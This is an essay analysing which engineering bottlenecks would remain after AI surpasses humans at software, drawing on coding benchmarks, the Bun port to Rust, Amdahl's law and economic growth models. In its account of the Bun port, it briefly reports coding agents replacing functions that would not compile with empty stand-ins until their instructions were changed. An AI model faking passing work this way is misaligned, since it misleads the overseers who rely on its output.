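# What would still hold engineering back once AI surpasses humans at software, and for how long

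## What it means for AI to surpass humans at software, and what could remain

Engineering is the work of designing, building and maintaining things that have to function, such as programs, chips, bridges, medical devices and power plants. Nearly all of it involves software. Since 2025, coding agents (AI systems that plan, write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input) have begun to finish software projects that would take a skilled person weeks. If AI becomes better than people at all software work, other parts of engineering will limit its overall speed. Which parts those are, for how long, and what a human engineer could still add to them depend first on what "software work" includes.

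### Coding, software engineering and engineering

Coding means turning a description of what a program should do into a program that does it. Software engineering contains coding and a good deal more: settling what the description should be, restructuring old code, moving systems from one language to another, testing, reviewing other people's changes, releasing them, and keeping the result running for years. Armando Solar-Lezama, a computer scientist at MIT, complained in MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025) that popular accounts shrink the profession to "the undergrad programming part", in which somebody hands over a specification for a small function. (A specification is a statement of what a system must do, against which one can check it.)

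The same article listed large migrations and code bases of millions of lines as work where AI still struggled. Part of that list was out of date in less than a year, when one engineer used AI agents to move a program of half a million lines into another language. The list still describes the job well, but it looks like a poor guide to which parts will stay with people.

Engineering as a whole is broader still. A company that makes heart pumps writes software for them, but it also machines parts, runs the pumps for months to see what wears out, conducts clinical trials, applies for regulatory approval and trains surgeons. Better software speeds up some of this work, such as simulation, but leaves other steps about as slow as before.

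### The superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses the term "superhuman coder" for an AI that surpasses people at coding. Under its definition, an AI company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent would finish the coding tasks of AI research, on average, in a thirtieth of the time the company's best engineer needs. The agents would have to cover every researcher's area of expertise.

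A company with 200 research engineers would then have 6,000 agents, each doing in one day what takes the best engineer six working weeks. With 30 times as many workers, each 30 times as fast, the company would have 900 times the engineering labour, all at the standard of its best employee.

The definition is also demanding about the kind of work. On the way to the milestone, Lifland and Jurkovic expect agents to handle code bases of more than 500,000 lines and several projects that depend on one another. They also expect agents to work without ready-made tests and from only a vague description of what the project should deliver. By the time a superhuman coder exists, then, much of the need to write precise instructions for AI will be gone, though many people guess that this will be the programmer's remaining job.

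The two forecasters' definition of a superhuman coder covers implementing an experiment, but not coming up with the idea for it or ranking it against others. It does not require research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running and interpreting their results, although the forecasters expect the first superhuman coder to match at least a median researcher in this skill. They wrote the definition for work inside an AI company, so it does not address customers, regulators, factories or laboratories.

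The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, now tracks a slightly weaker milestone, the Automated Coder. An AI system qualifies when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. In mid-2026 the group still placed this milestone in the future. One of its forecasters estimated that AI was speeding up coding work at AI companies by a factor of about 2, and guessed that the milestone would correspond to a factor of about 20.

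### Where AI stood in late 2026

The clearest measurements of long programming work come from *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI built with METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. A model receives a program that it can run but whose source code it cannot see, plus documentation and some sample tests, and must write the whole program from scratch. The 25 target programs range from Unix utilities to interpreters and cryptographic tools. To solve a task, the new program must reproduce the original's output exactly on every test, and on average about a third of the tests are hidden from the model.

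Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions of gotree failed one of 2,001 tests. On one of the largest tasks, a model worked for 19 days without human intervention, at a cost of $2,600. Clark's AI research newsletter, *Import AI 466*, quotes overall results showing that models produced at least one perfect version of 17 of the 25 programs and came within 1% of perfect on four more. They struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

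I have two reservations about these figures. The first is that the target programs are open source, so the models have probably seen the originals during training. Models did rebuild several programs whose code they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some whose code they did seem to have memorised. This suggests that memory did not drive the results, though it may have helped. The second reservation seems to me more important for engineering in general. Few real projects begin with a precise specification, but here, as Epoch AI notes, the existing program, its documentation and the tests together act as one.

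*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to ordinary paid work. It uses 240 finished freelance projects in fields such as game development, product design, architecture and data analysis. Half had taken the professional more than 11.5 hours, and a few had taken over 100. An AI agent gets the same brief and input files, and trained evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on November 9, 2026, passed on 41.3%, according to the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The same table lists 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

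Almost three projects in five still fail, but after a rise like that we can infer little about next year from present failures. The work that Mazeika and colleagues left out may be more informative. They excluded physical labour, such as local photography; work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a site's search ranking; and projects that require interaction with people. A standard test cannot easily accommodate such work, but its exclusion means that an agent could score 100% on the index without doing any of it. They also dropped back-end development, which evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, so the index covers less software engineering than its name might suggest.

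One example from production software is Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs. It has over 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Sumner, describes moving its 535,496 lines from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days that May, using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. (Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner works there.) At the peak, about 64 Claude agents worked at once. The computing would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, and adds that in practice nobody would have attempted it.

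His own part in those 11 days is worth going through, because it is a fair sample of what one engineer still did in 2026:

- He picked the problem. Bun kept suffering from memory errors, many of which Rust's compiler rejects before a program can run.
- He made the two large design decisions: to convert everything at once, and to keep the new code so close to the old that his team could still maintain it.
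- He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, which became a written guide for the agents, and then tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files.
- He watched the output and corrected the process. When agents overwrote one another's work, or replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins, he had their instructions changed and left the code to them.
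- He confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself, and merged the result.

Claude wrote the code, and other Claude agents reviewed every line. Here too, the old Bun and a test suite with over a million checks already provided an exact specification. It still had gaps, and the port introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed.

Neither MirrorCode nor Bun, then, tells us much about projects where nobody has yet worked out what the result should be. There are signs of movement in that direction. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch. At Anthropic itself, people were still in charge of AI research in autumn 2026. METR spent 11 weeks investigating the company's research and found that most of the acceleration came from researchers using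 the models as assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### Why a bottleneck can last

A bottleneck is the step whose speed or capacity limits the output of the whole process at a given moment, and which step that is can change. For years the labour of writing the code ruled out rewriting Bun. Once agents could write it in 11 days, the limit became confidence in the result. Sumner merged the port on May 14 but was not yet sure enough of it to release it. On July 8 there was still no numbered public release, although Anthropic had been shipping the port inside its own coding tool since June 17. Willison (2026), a software developer, found a preview of the officially unreleased Bun 1.4.0 in his copy of that tool. The eight weeks from the merge to July 8 were five times as long as the port itself took, though the team also made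 other improvements in that time.

Durability is how long a bottleneck continues to limit output after AI surpasses humans at software engineering. A bottleneck that disappears before then has no durability, even if it causes engineers a lot of trouble today.

A step might still hold engineering back for four reasons, each of which would take a different kind of change to remove. The most familiar is that AI cannot yet do the task. Better AI removes this reason, and the Remote Labor Index suggests that this can happen fast for work at a computer. It may take much longer for manual tasks, or for tasks where nobody has found a good way to measure success and therefore to train AI to achieve it.

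Other tasks take physical time no matter who does them. To show that a pump can survive a year of wear, engineers have to run it for a year unless they have a faster process or a trustworthy substitute, such as a simulation checked against real pumps. More machines let a company test many pumps at once, but each test takes just as long. A more capable AI doesn't make pumps wear faster, but it can help engineers find a faster process or a substitute, so this limit depends partly on AI progress.

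Rules or trust also require a person at some steps. If a law demands a licensed engineer's signature, even a model that outperforms every licensed engineer can't replace that signature until legislators amend the law. Trust is less rigid than law because it can grow with a record of good results, but that record takes time to build.

Lastly, however capable AI becomes, people may still want to make some decisions themselves, such as what a town builds on its waterfront, which product a founder wants to make, or how much risk a patient accepts for a better implant. They might delegate these decisions anyway, for convenience or because competitors who delegate move faster. That would be a change in what people want or tolerate, and its timing is hard to predict.

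Most real steps involve several of these reasons at once. A model could have pressed the merge button on Bun, but a person did it because there were doubts about the code, because the maintainer was responsible to his users, and probably also because it was his project. One way to separate the reasons is to suppose that AI could do the task perfectly from tomorrow, then ask what would still take time and who would still insist on being involved.

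### Bottlenecks and human roles

A step can still limit progress without needing people, and the reverse is also possible. A chip factory takes weeks to process a wafer of silicon, and that wait may well be what limits a hardware project, yet the designer waiting for the chip has nothing to do in the factory. If AI also ran the factory, the wait could remain a severe bottleneck without employing anyone.

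Conversely, a person can improve the result at a step that causes little delay. The discussion behind the Bun porting guide took three hours, about 1% of the 11 days. Halving that time would hardly have brought the merge forward, but the agents relied on the guide for every file they translated, so a bad guide could have spoiled the whole port.

Someone who wants to know how fast technology will advance should therefore look for the slowest steps, whether or not anyone works at them. An engineer wondering about the future of the profession has to ask at which steps a person's involvement makes the outcome better, or makes it acceptable to others. The answer can change even if the bottleneck stays the same. The porting guide was valuable in May 2026 because the agents did better with an experienced maintainer's advice. A superhuman coder, which by definition can work from a vague description,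 might have written an equally good guide alone, but somebody would still have had to want Bun ported to Rust.

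## How much a remaining task limits the whole

Finishing Bun's porting guide faster would have gained almost nothing. The general rule is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. Speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part took. *Amdahl's law and agentic coding*, an essay on programming with AI, gives the example of a recipe that takes 15 minutes of chopping and 45 minutes of roasting. Buying the vegetables ready-cut reduces the chopping to one minute. That makes the step 15 times as fast, but only shortens the time to make dinner from 60 minutes to 46.

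### Amdahl's law and a programmer's week

Suppose a job takes one unit of time and a fraction p of it goes to coding. If coding becomes k times as fast, it takes p/k, while everything else still takes 1 − p. The whole job is then faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/k)

However large k becomes, this factor stays below 1/(1 − p).

Estimates of p vary widely, partly because researchers count different activities as coding. In *Time Warp* (2025), a survey of developers at Microsoft, coding took about 11% of the working week, slightly less than meetings and other communication. *Today was a Good Day*, which used 5,971 responses from Microsoft developers about their workdays, found 15%, according to *The Daily Life of Software Engineers during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021). Researchers who watched developers instead of asking them found 32.3%, according to Never Work in Theory's *Software Developers'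 Perceptions of Productivity* (2015). *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a study that found more than 60%, but that figure includes related work such as debugging and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does).

Free and instant coding would therefore speed up the whole job by a factor of about 1.1 on the lowest of these figures and 2.5 on the highest. An AI that codes 30 times as fast as a person would already give factors of 1.1 and 2.4 respectively, so making it faster still would add very little.

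Even the higher figure probably understates the speed-up if AI surpassed people at all software work. *Knowledge Activation* also cites a study of 78 professionals over 3,148 working hours, which found that they spent about 58% of their time understanding existing programs. An agent that rewrites half a million lines has to understand them too, and agents already review one another's changes. If only meetings and communication remained, at 12% of the week, the speed-up would be about eightfold. Some of those meetings coordinate the people who write the code, so they might shrink too. Still, a tenfold speed-up would require everything that people go on doing to fit into a tenth of the original time.

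Amdahl's law assumes a job keeps the same steps in the same amounts. In practice, a team with free code would use more of it, perhaps to reduce its need for something scarce. How far that helps depends on how well code can substitute for the scarce thing, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution.

### Weak links

The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, the qualities of all the steps in making a product are multiplied together to give its value. If a product needs ten steps and each reaches 90% of perfection, the product has only 35% of its possible value. Perfecting nine of the steps raises this to 90%, and it can't go higher until somebody improves the tenth.

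Because the steps multiply, improving the last imperfect one also becomes more valuable as the others improve. Raising it from 80% to 90% adds about 4 points of value when the other nine are at 90%, and 10 points when they are perfect. There are more radiologists today than in 2016, and they earn more, although the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that year that hospitals should stop training them. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) explains this by the same logic. Radiologists do more than read scans, and better scan-reading makes the rest of their work worth more. Jones expects wages to fall where AI takes over every task in a job, and gives Uber drivers as an example. Engineers' pay could rise while some essential task still needs them, then fall once none does.

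Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built a model of the whole economy on weak links, meaning tasks that others cannot replace, so that their scarcity limits total output. With finitely many tasks, their production function is

Y = Z × (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task, the α's weight the tasks by importance, and Z covers general gains in productivity. Either people or machines can do a task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ below one, which makes every task essential and keeps total output finite even if some tasks become infinitely plentiful.

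How much would the economy gain if AI made some tasks infinitely productive? In a competitive market, each task's term makes up the same fraction of the sum in the brackets as the task's share of total spending. Let s be the combined share of the tasks that AI takes over. As their output goes to infinity, their terms go to zero, because the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. The sum shrinks to 1 − s of its old value, and the outer exponent turns that into growth in output by a factor of

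(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. With σ = 1/2, the outer exponent is −1, so infinitely productive software makes the economy 1/0.98 times as large, a gain of about 2%. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks worth a third of GDP, which is Jones and Tonetti's rough figure for cognitive work, the gain would be 50% with σ = 1/2 but only about 11% with σ = 0.2.

The table gives output afterwards as a multiple of output before.

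| Share made infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.38 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| 95% | 2.11 | 3.61 | 20 | 8,000 |

The elasticity σ hardly matters if AI takes over a small share of the economy, but at 95% it makes the difference between doubling output and multiplying it by thousands. Anyone who expects AI to take over most tasks therefore needs a good estimate of σ.

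The formula probably understates the gain in two ways. The 2% roughly matches the official category of publishing industries, which includes software companies but not programmers at banks or car makers. The formula also holds every other input fixed. If the people AI replaces can do the remaining tasks, output rises further. In a team whose only input is interchangeable labour, this multiplies output by another 1/(1 − s), so with a third of the work automated and σ = 0.2, output rises by 66% instead of 11%. Jones and Tonetti include such movement of labour in their simulations. It is unclear how much of it would happen in engineering, since a good programmer can't necessarily run a clinical trial.

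The evidence on σ is indirect. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, mainly because studies of how easily capital replaces labour give values from about 0.3 to 0.7, which are upper bounds for σ in their model. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates σ more directly for software. It finds an elasticity of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, based on how gains in written code shrink before software is released. The data run from 2022 to 2026, when most teams still organised reviews and releases around the amount of code that people could write. The elasticity could well be higher once teams have had time to reorganise.

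### Two simulated futures

The formula describes a single jump. To get dates, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. New ideas make machines better, machines become cheaper than people at more tasks, output grows, and a fixed fraction of the output pays for research that produces more ideas.

They run the loop at two speeds. In the slow case, machines improve at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs, the rate they estimate for US private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Whether machines can eventually do every task makes almost no visible difference for 75 years.

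In the fast case, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, meaning that growth has accelerated beyond what the model can describe. This happens only if machines can do every essential task. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which the paper sets at 0.5% a year "via introspection".

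The fast case starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the long-run American average, and takes roughly 40 years to reach the explosion. An economy that departed from its past growth trend later than the simulated one would presumably also reach the explosion later.

These dates depend heavily on how fast automation has gone so far, which is poorly measured. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks of each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one at different dates. For private business, its answers imply that the automated share of tasks rose from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023, or that firms automated about 2% of the remaining tasks each year. If the true rate were half as high, the estimated advantage of machines over people in private business would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In a disclaimer to their January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti called the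 use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

The model's results have also changed between versions. The January paper put output 19% above trend by 2060, while the March version put income per person 13% above trend. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a February talk by the two economists, reports about two centuries until infinite income if machines eventually do everything. By May, Jones was showing 13% growth in 2040 in the fast case, up from just under 10% in March. These changes are a reason to use the model for understanding what delays growth and to put little weight on any particular year, though they don't refute the model.

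### Can firms design around a weak link?

Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks, each of which people have always done in some form. Farmers once tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor, but in the model these are all the same task. One objection is that firms redesign the whole process when an input becomes cheap, as the Bun port shows on a small scale. Translating everything at once made sense only because code had become so cheap, and the existing tests replaced much of the human review.

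The history of computing can test this reply, though Jones and Tonetti use it to argue for weak links. Computers' share of US business income rose to about 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. An elasticity below one predicts a falling share, but this fall looks remarkably small. If firms had kept using computers for exactly the same tasks, then with σ = 0.3 a hundredfold drop in the price of computing would have reduced the share about 25-fold, to less than 0.2%. The share probably held up because firms kept finding new uses for computers.

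The model allows for redesign by treating it as automation of further tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that without any new automation after 1950, private business would have lost at least 87% of its growth in productivity (output for given amounts of labour and capital). So redesign has driven much of past growth, and the historical pace of automation already includes it. To show that the model is too slow, a critic has to argue that firms will redesign faster than they did around electricity or computers. That is plausible if AI does the redesigning, but organisations also have to accept the new process.

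### Could AI automate the weak links too?

Jones and Tonetti's historical data come mostly from single-purpose machines. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that AI that can apply what it learns on one task to others should break the trend. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical human at general labour around 2030, and therefore predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work likely to stay with people for decades include rewiring a renovated building, negotiating a delicate business deal and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to exceed human productivity by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires.

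The logic is sound, and Jones and Tonetti accept it. In their model, too, growth can explode once machines have taken over the last weak links. They disagree with the critic about how fast automation will proceed. For work at a computer, recent evidence favours the critic. The best agent's failure rate on the Remote Labor Index fell by 40% over about 13 months, while firms in the slow simulation automate about 2% of the remaining tasks in a year. This comparison somewhat overstates the speed of automation, since passing a test project is only the beginning of automating a task in a real company. Even so, the gap is large enough that the historical rate looks like a poor guide to cognitive work. The index includes no physical tasks, so it offers little support for the prediction about robots.

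A task that takes physical time, such as a heart pump's wear test, can stay slow even after it is automated. In the model, by contrast, weak links are slow because people do them, and a task improves at the machines' pace once machines take it over. Bayesian Investor expects the weak links after 2030 to be mostly things that involve no human labour, such as energy. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) adds land, natural resources, and organisational and political change.

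Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that Jones and Tonetti's model also omits companies' ability to choose where to direct their research. In the model, a single stock of ideas raises productivity on all tasks, in a pattern that nobody chooses. In reality, a company losing money at one bottleneck will direct its research there, and AI would give it more researchers to direct. Coey also suggests adding a stock of "digital workers" that grows with investment, since slow-growing human labour is the main drag in the model. Coey concedes that such extensions are much easier to propose than to build, and does not estimate how much they would change the dates.

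### Fewer slow steps through better choices

Jones writes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. These decisions are a weak link. If AI became good at making them, it might also relieve other weak links by reducing the number of slow steps a project needs.

Consider a made-up hardware project that spends 20% of its time on design and 80% on eight rounds of building and testing prototypes. Instant design speeds it up by a factor of only 1.25. If the designs are also so much better that two rounds are enough, the whole project takes a fifth of the original time, even though each round takes as long as before. Amdahl's law still holds, but a manager who applied it to the original shares of time would have expected far too small a speedup. Coey makes the related point that AI might help scientists explore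 the possible hypotheses more efficiently.

Better judgement can reduce the number of real tests only so far, because somebody usually has to run at least one to confirm the final design, and regulators may insist on more. It also doesn't reduce the number of attempts much when a project fails for reasons nobody could have predicted from existing data. The saving is likely to be largest in fields where engineers now learn by trial and error what they could have worked out through good enough analysis.

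### Explosive growth from software research

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest quantitative challenge to the case for slow growth. Jones and Tonetti model one stock of ideas, while this paper models several research sectors that help one another. For example, better software speeds up hardware research, and better hardware speeds up software research. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find.

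In a simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of the research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. A singularity here is the same mathematical event as Jones and Tonetti's infinite income. The small share needed outside software suggests that growth could take off before AI replaces most chemists or mechanical engineers.

One model needs six years and another about 40, even in its fast case, and much of the difference probably comes from the data behind them. Davidson and colleagues extrapolate from AI, which has improved faster than almost any other technology, while Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from the computer industry since 1987. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough, which is close to what the two sides disagree about. A superhuman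 coder would not be enough for the scenario, because software research also includes choosing and running experiments, which may run short of computing power. Trammell and Korinek, in a review of the economics of advanced AI, conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, but that automating research alone might not.

For engineering, six years is possible under favourable assumptions, but those assumptions depend on steps outside software that neither model represents in any detail. Growth would be 2.5% in 2075 if AI automated work no faster than earlier machines did, which already looks doubtful for cognitive work.

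### Three quantities behind a durability estimate

To estimate how long a step will keep limiting engineering, we need to know its share of total development time, how easily something else can replace it, and how fast AI is automating it. If a heart pump takes four years to develop and one of those years goes to a wear test, the test's share is a quarter.

The test takes a quarter of development time, so if everything else became instant, development would be only four times as fast. The test would then take up all of the remaining time. A step's current share of development time can therefore badly understate how important it will become.

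The limit stays there unless something can replace some or all of the remaining task. If regulators and surgeons accepted a simulation in place of nine of the twelve months, the same project could in principle take three months, 16 times as fast as at the start. A legally required signature may have no substitute, but signing takes little time, so it causes long delays only when too few people are entitled to sign.

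How long the remaining tasks limit engineering depends on how fast AI takes them over. If AI takes over 2% of the remaining tasks each year, half of them are still left after about 35 years. At 4%, the approximate rate in Jones and Tonetti's fast case, reaching that point takes 17 years, and at the recent pace of the Remote Labor Index it takes about a year and a half. These rates don't apply to the wear test. How long that test remains a limit depends on how quickly engineers can build a simulation that others trust.

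## Deciding what to build

Before anyone can test a heart pump or release a payment page, somebody has to decide what it should do. Now that agents write most of the code, this decision takes up a growing part of many software projects. In *How to Get Through the Product Management Bottleneck*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng calls it the "product management bottleneck", after the work of choosing which products and features to build. In a Stanford lecture, he said teams need fewer and fewer engineers per product manager, in some cases only one. Cat Wu, who works on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that the time between having an idea and building it had fallen to perhaps a week, from six to twelve months.

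### The decide-execute-deliver model

*Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides software work into three layers. Deciding means framing the problem, specifying what the software should do and planning the work. Executing means designing and writing the software. Delivering means testing, integrating and maintaining it. A team may switch between the layers many times in a project.

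Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, call this a sandwich in which AI has shrunk the middle layer and left the outer two about as thick as before. They think teams now spend their effort deciding what to build, verifying and answering for what they deliver, and understanding the code, the business and its surroundings well enough to do both. They cite the study by Demirer and colleagues, in which AI agents led developers to write eight times as many lines of code but publish only 30% more releases. In a part of that study on mobile apps, total app use did not rise. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to the limited time people have for apps, but it may also be that few of the new apps were worth using.

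They accept that AI will take over more and more decisions. They argue that once every company can delegate a decision to AI, making it well gives no company an advantage, and people turn to harder, higher-level decisions. Because software keeps growing more complex, they see no limit to this process.

The engineers who keep ChatGPT fast have already moved up in this way. According to OpenAI, they used to investigate each slowdown by reading logs and comparing traces. Later they asked an agent for help, then wrote down their method as instructions it could reuse. Eventually they noticed they were mostly copying alerts into the agent and its findings back out. Now the alert starts an agent, which investigates and proposes a fix, while engineers design the workflow and review the fixes. In a little over three months, agents handled more than 1,700 investigations this way.

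This example supports the claim that people move up to higher-level decisions, but it doesn't show that they can keep doing so indefinitely. People will keep the highest decisions only if AI stays worse at them or if people insist on making them. Growing complexity is no reason to expect AI to stay worse, because it makes decisions harder for people too. Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger point when they add that societies can choose to keep people in control even if the technical barriers disappear. There may also be much less work at the higher levels, because one set of instructions for investigating slowdowns replaces many investigations.

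### One instruction, two programs

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example of how much a short request can leave open. An online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner tells a coding agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The agent could read this as an instruction to send the payment again after every timeout. It could also decide that the goal is to get the order paid, and first check whether the money has already arrived. Both readings are sensible, but the shop's logs show that most timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation was lost.

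Suppose 1,000 payments time out in a month, but 900 of them actually succeeded. The first program meets its specification but charges 900 customers twice, while the second resends only the 100 payments that failed. Both programs would pass a test that interrupts a payment and then checks that the order is paid.

*The Specification Paradox* (Sirqueira and Faciroli, 2026) calls this "specification overfitting". The paradox is that as AI gets better at generating software, more depends on people writing good specifications. An experienced programmer may notice that a request makes no sense and ask about it, whereas an AI system may turn one reading of it into code, tests and documentation at once, so the tests repeat any mistake in that reading. Gaps and contradictions that nobody fixes become "specification debt", which carries over into every later version of the software.

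By the weak-link logic, a good specification does seem to be worth more when everything after it is nearly perfect, but that doesn't mean people have to write it. The shop's owner did not know the missing requirement, and any agent could have found it in the logs.

The same reply applies to an older argument from Fred Brooks's essay *No Silver Bullet*, which Sirqueira and Faciroli draw on, as do Narayanan and Kapoor. Brooks separated the accidental difficulty of software, which comes from clumsy tools, from the essential difficulty of working out what the software should do. He argued that better tools remove only the accidental difficulty. But an agent that works out from the logs that customers must pay once is resolving some of the essential difficulty.

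### Finding out what users want

Some of the information a specification needs is already recorded. Liu and colleagues examined 100 real conversations between developers and coding agents. In 56% of them, the opening instruction left out something that later proved necessary. The information already available to the agent was enough to infer 52% of the useful requirements that users added later.

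Current models often fail to discover requirements they aren't given. The same researchers built 64 tasks, each with five requirements that an agent can discover by reading files or running experiments. The opening instruction states at most two of them. The eight strongest models tested met all five requirements in 61% to 83% of tasks when given a complete specification, but in only 3% to 28% on the first attempt when given the short instruction. After three rounds of complaints from a simulated user, the best model reached 62.5%.

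The researchers examined 100 failures and found that the agent had mishandled evidence in 72 of them. Sometimes the agent's own test run printed the problem, and the agent never fixed it. Limited capability caused these failures, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor write that other factors have kept AI from taking over decisions about what to build. The tests left out the strongest models of autumn 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, for which the gap may already be smaller.

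Other requirements exist only in people's heads, and an agent has to ask for them. In *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents build 480 projects from vague requests and may ask a simulated user up to 16 questions. The best model uncovered about 70% of the hidden requirements but passed only 38.2% of the tests. On a subset of smaller projects, six models received all the answers in advance. Four of them still did worse than with a complete, orderly specification, so they had trouble using answers as well as getting them.

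Results with real interviews are mixed. The system in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) inferred unstated needs from interview transcripts, and experts in the field judged 75% of them potentially useful. *ReqElicitGym* (2026) reports that when models conduct the interview themselves, they converse fluently but miss many unstated needs. Researchers are already training models to ask better questions about software tasks, as in *Asking What Matters* (2026), and nothing suggests that this skill is harder to train than programming was.

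People also know things that they could explain in a sentence but would never think to mention. In Stockholm, an AI called Mona manages a café for the company Andon Labs. Willison (2026) relays that it ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove, and then suggested using the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

Companies are now writing such facts down. At the security company Abnormal, agents that investigate bug reports also read transcripts of customer calls, which often explain a problem better than the report does. According to Abnormal's *How we turn raw Customer Bug Reports into merged PRs*, nearly 40 people have written 88 short files of knowledge that colleagues would otherwise keep in their heads, such as which product decisions are already settled. How long only people have this kind of knowledge depends largely on how much of their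 work they let an AI see.

### Conflicts, trade-offs and a measure of success

Suppose the shop has no record of whether some payments arrived. The sales department wants to ship the affected orders at once, and the finance department wants to hold them. If a paid order earns $10 and an unpaid one loses $40, shipping makes money on average only when more than 80% of these payments have gone through. An AI could estimate that percentage from past cases, or ship a random sample of the orders and see how many turn out to be paid.

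But the shop also has to decide how much a customer's annoyance at waiting should count, and how much it is willing to risk losing in a bad month. The two departments may not have firm views on this until they see the options. Sirqueira and Faciroli write that language models do not negotiate requirements or resolve conflicting intentions on their own. That describes how people use the models more than any fixed limit. An agent could interview both departments, show each the downsides of the other's policy and draft a compromise, but someone with the authority to commit the shop would still have to accept it.

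*AI and the Future of the Product Role* (Cagan, 2026) describes how good product teams gather such information today. They show prototypes to customers, engineers and the rest of the business to find out whether customers want the product and can use it, whether engineers can build it, and whether the business can support it. Cagan expects AI to shrink the jobs of product managers who mainly coordinate work that others have chosen, and expects those who find out what to build to matter more. In an interview reported in Thoughtworks' *Building what matters in the AI era with Marty Cagan*, Cagan says that failed products usually address a real problem but fail because they are not much better than the alternatives, which customers can hardly judge before they have something to try.

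The last step is to write down what will count as success. The Claude Code team releases new features to Anthropic's staff first, and to the public only if enough staff keep using them. A clear measure like this lets engineers and agents work without asking anyone, but it can be the wrong one. A tool for recovering lost files would do badly on it because people rarely need one. An AI could point that out and suggest another measure, but whether that measure is better again depends on what the company wants.

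### Can AI learn to choose products?

Voss (2026), in *We are all Product Engineers now*, calls deciding what to build the most durable part of software work, partly because Voss had not seen anyone put an agent on it. But three months earlier Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, had described hundreds of Claude instances that read user feedback and propose product ideas, according to WorkOS's *Key takeaways from Boris Cherny on building Claude Code* (2026). Most of the ideas were bad, but Cherny expected most to be good within months. Cherny helps sell the product, so this forecast deserves some scepticism.

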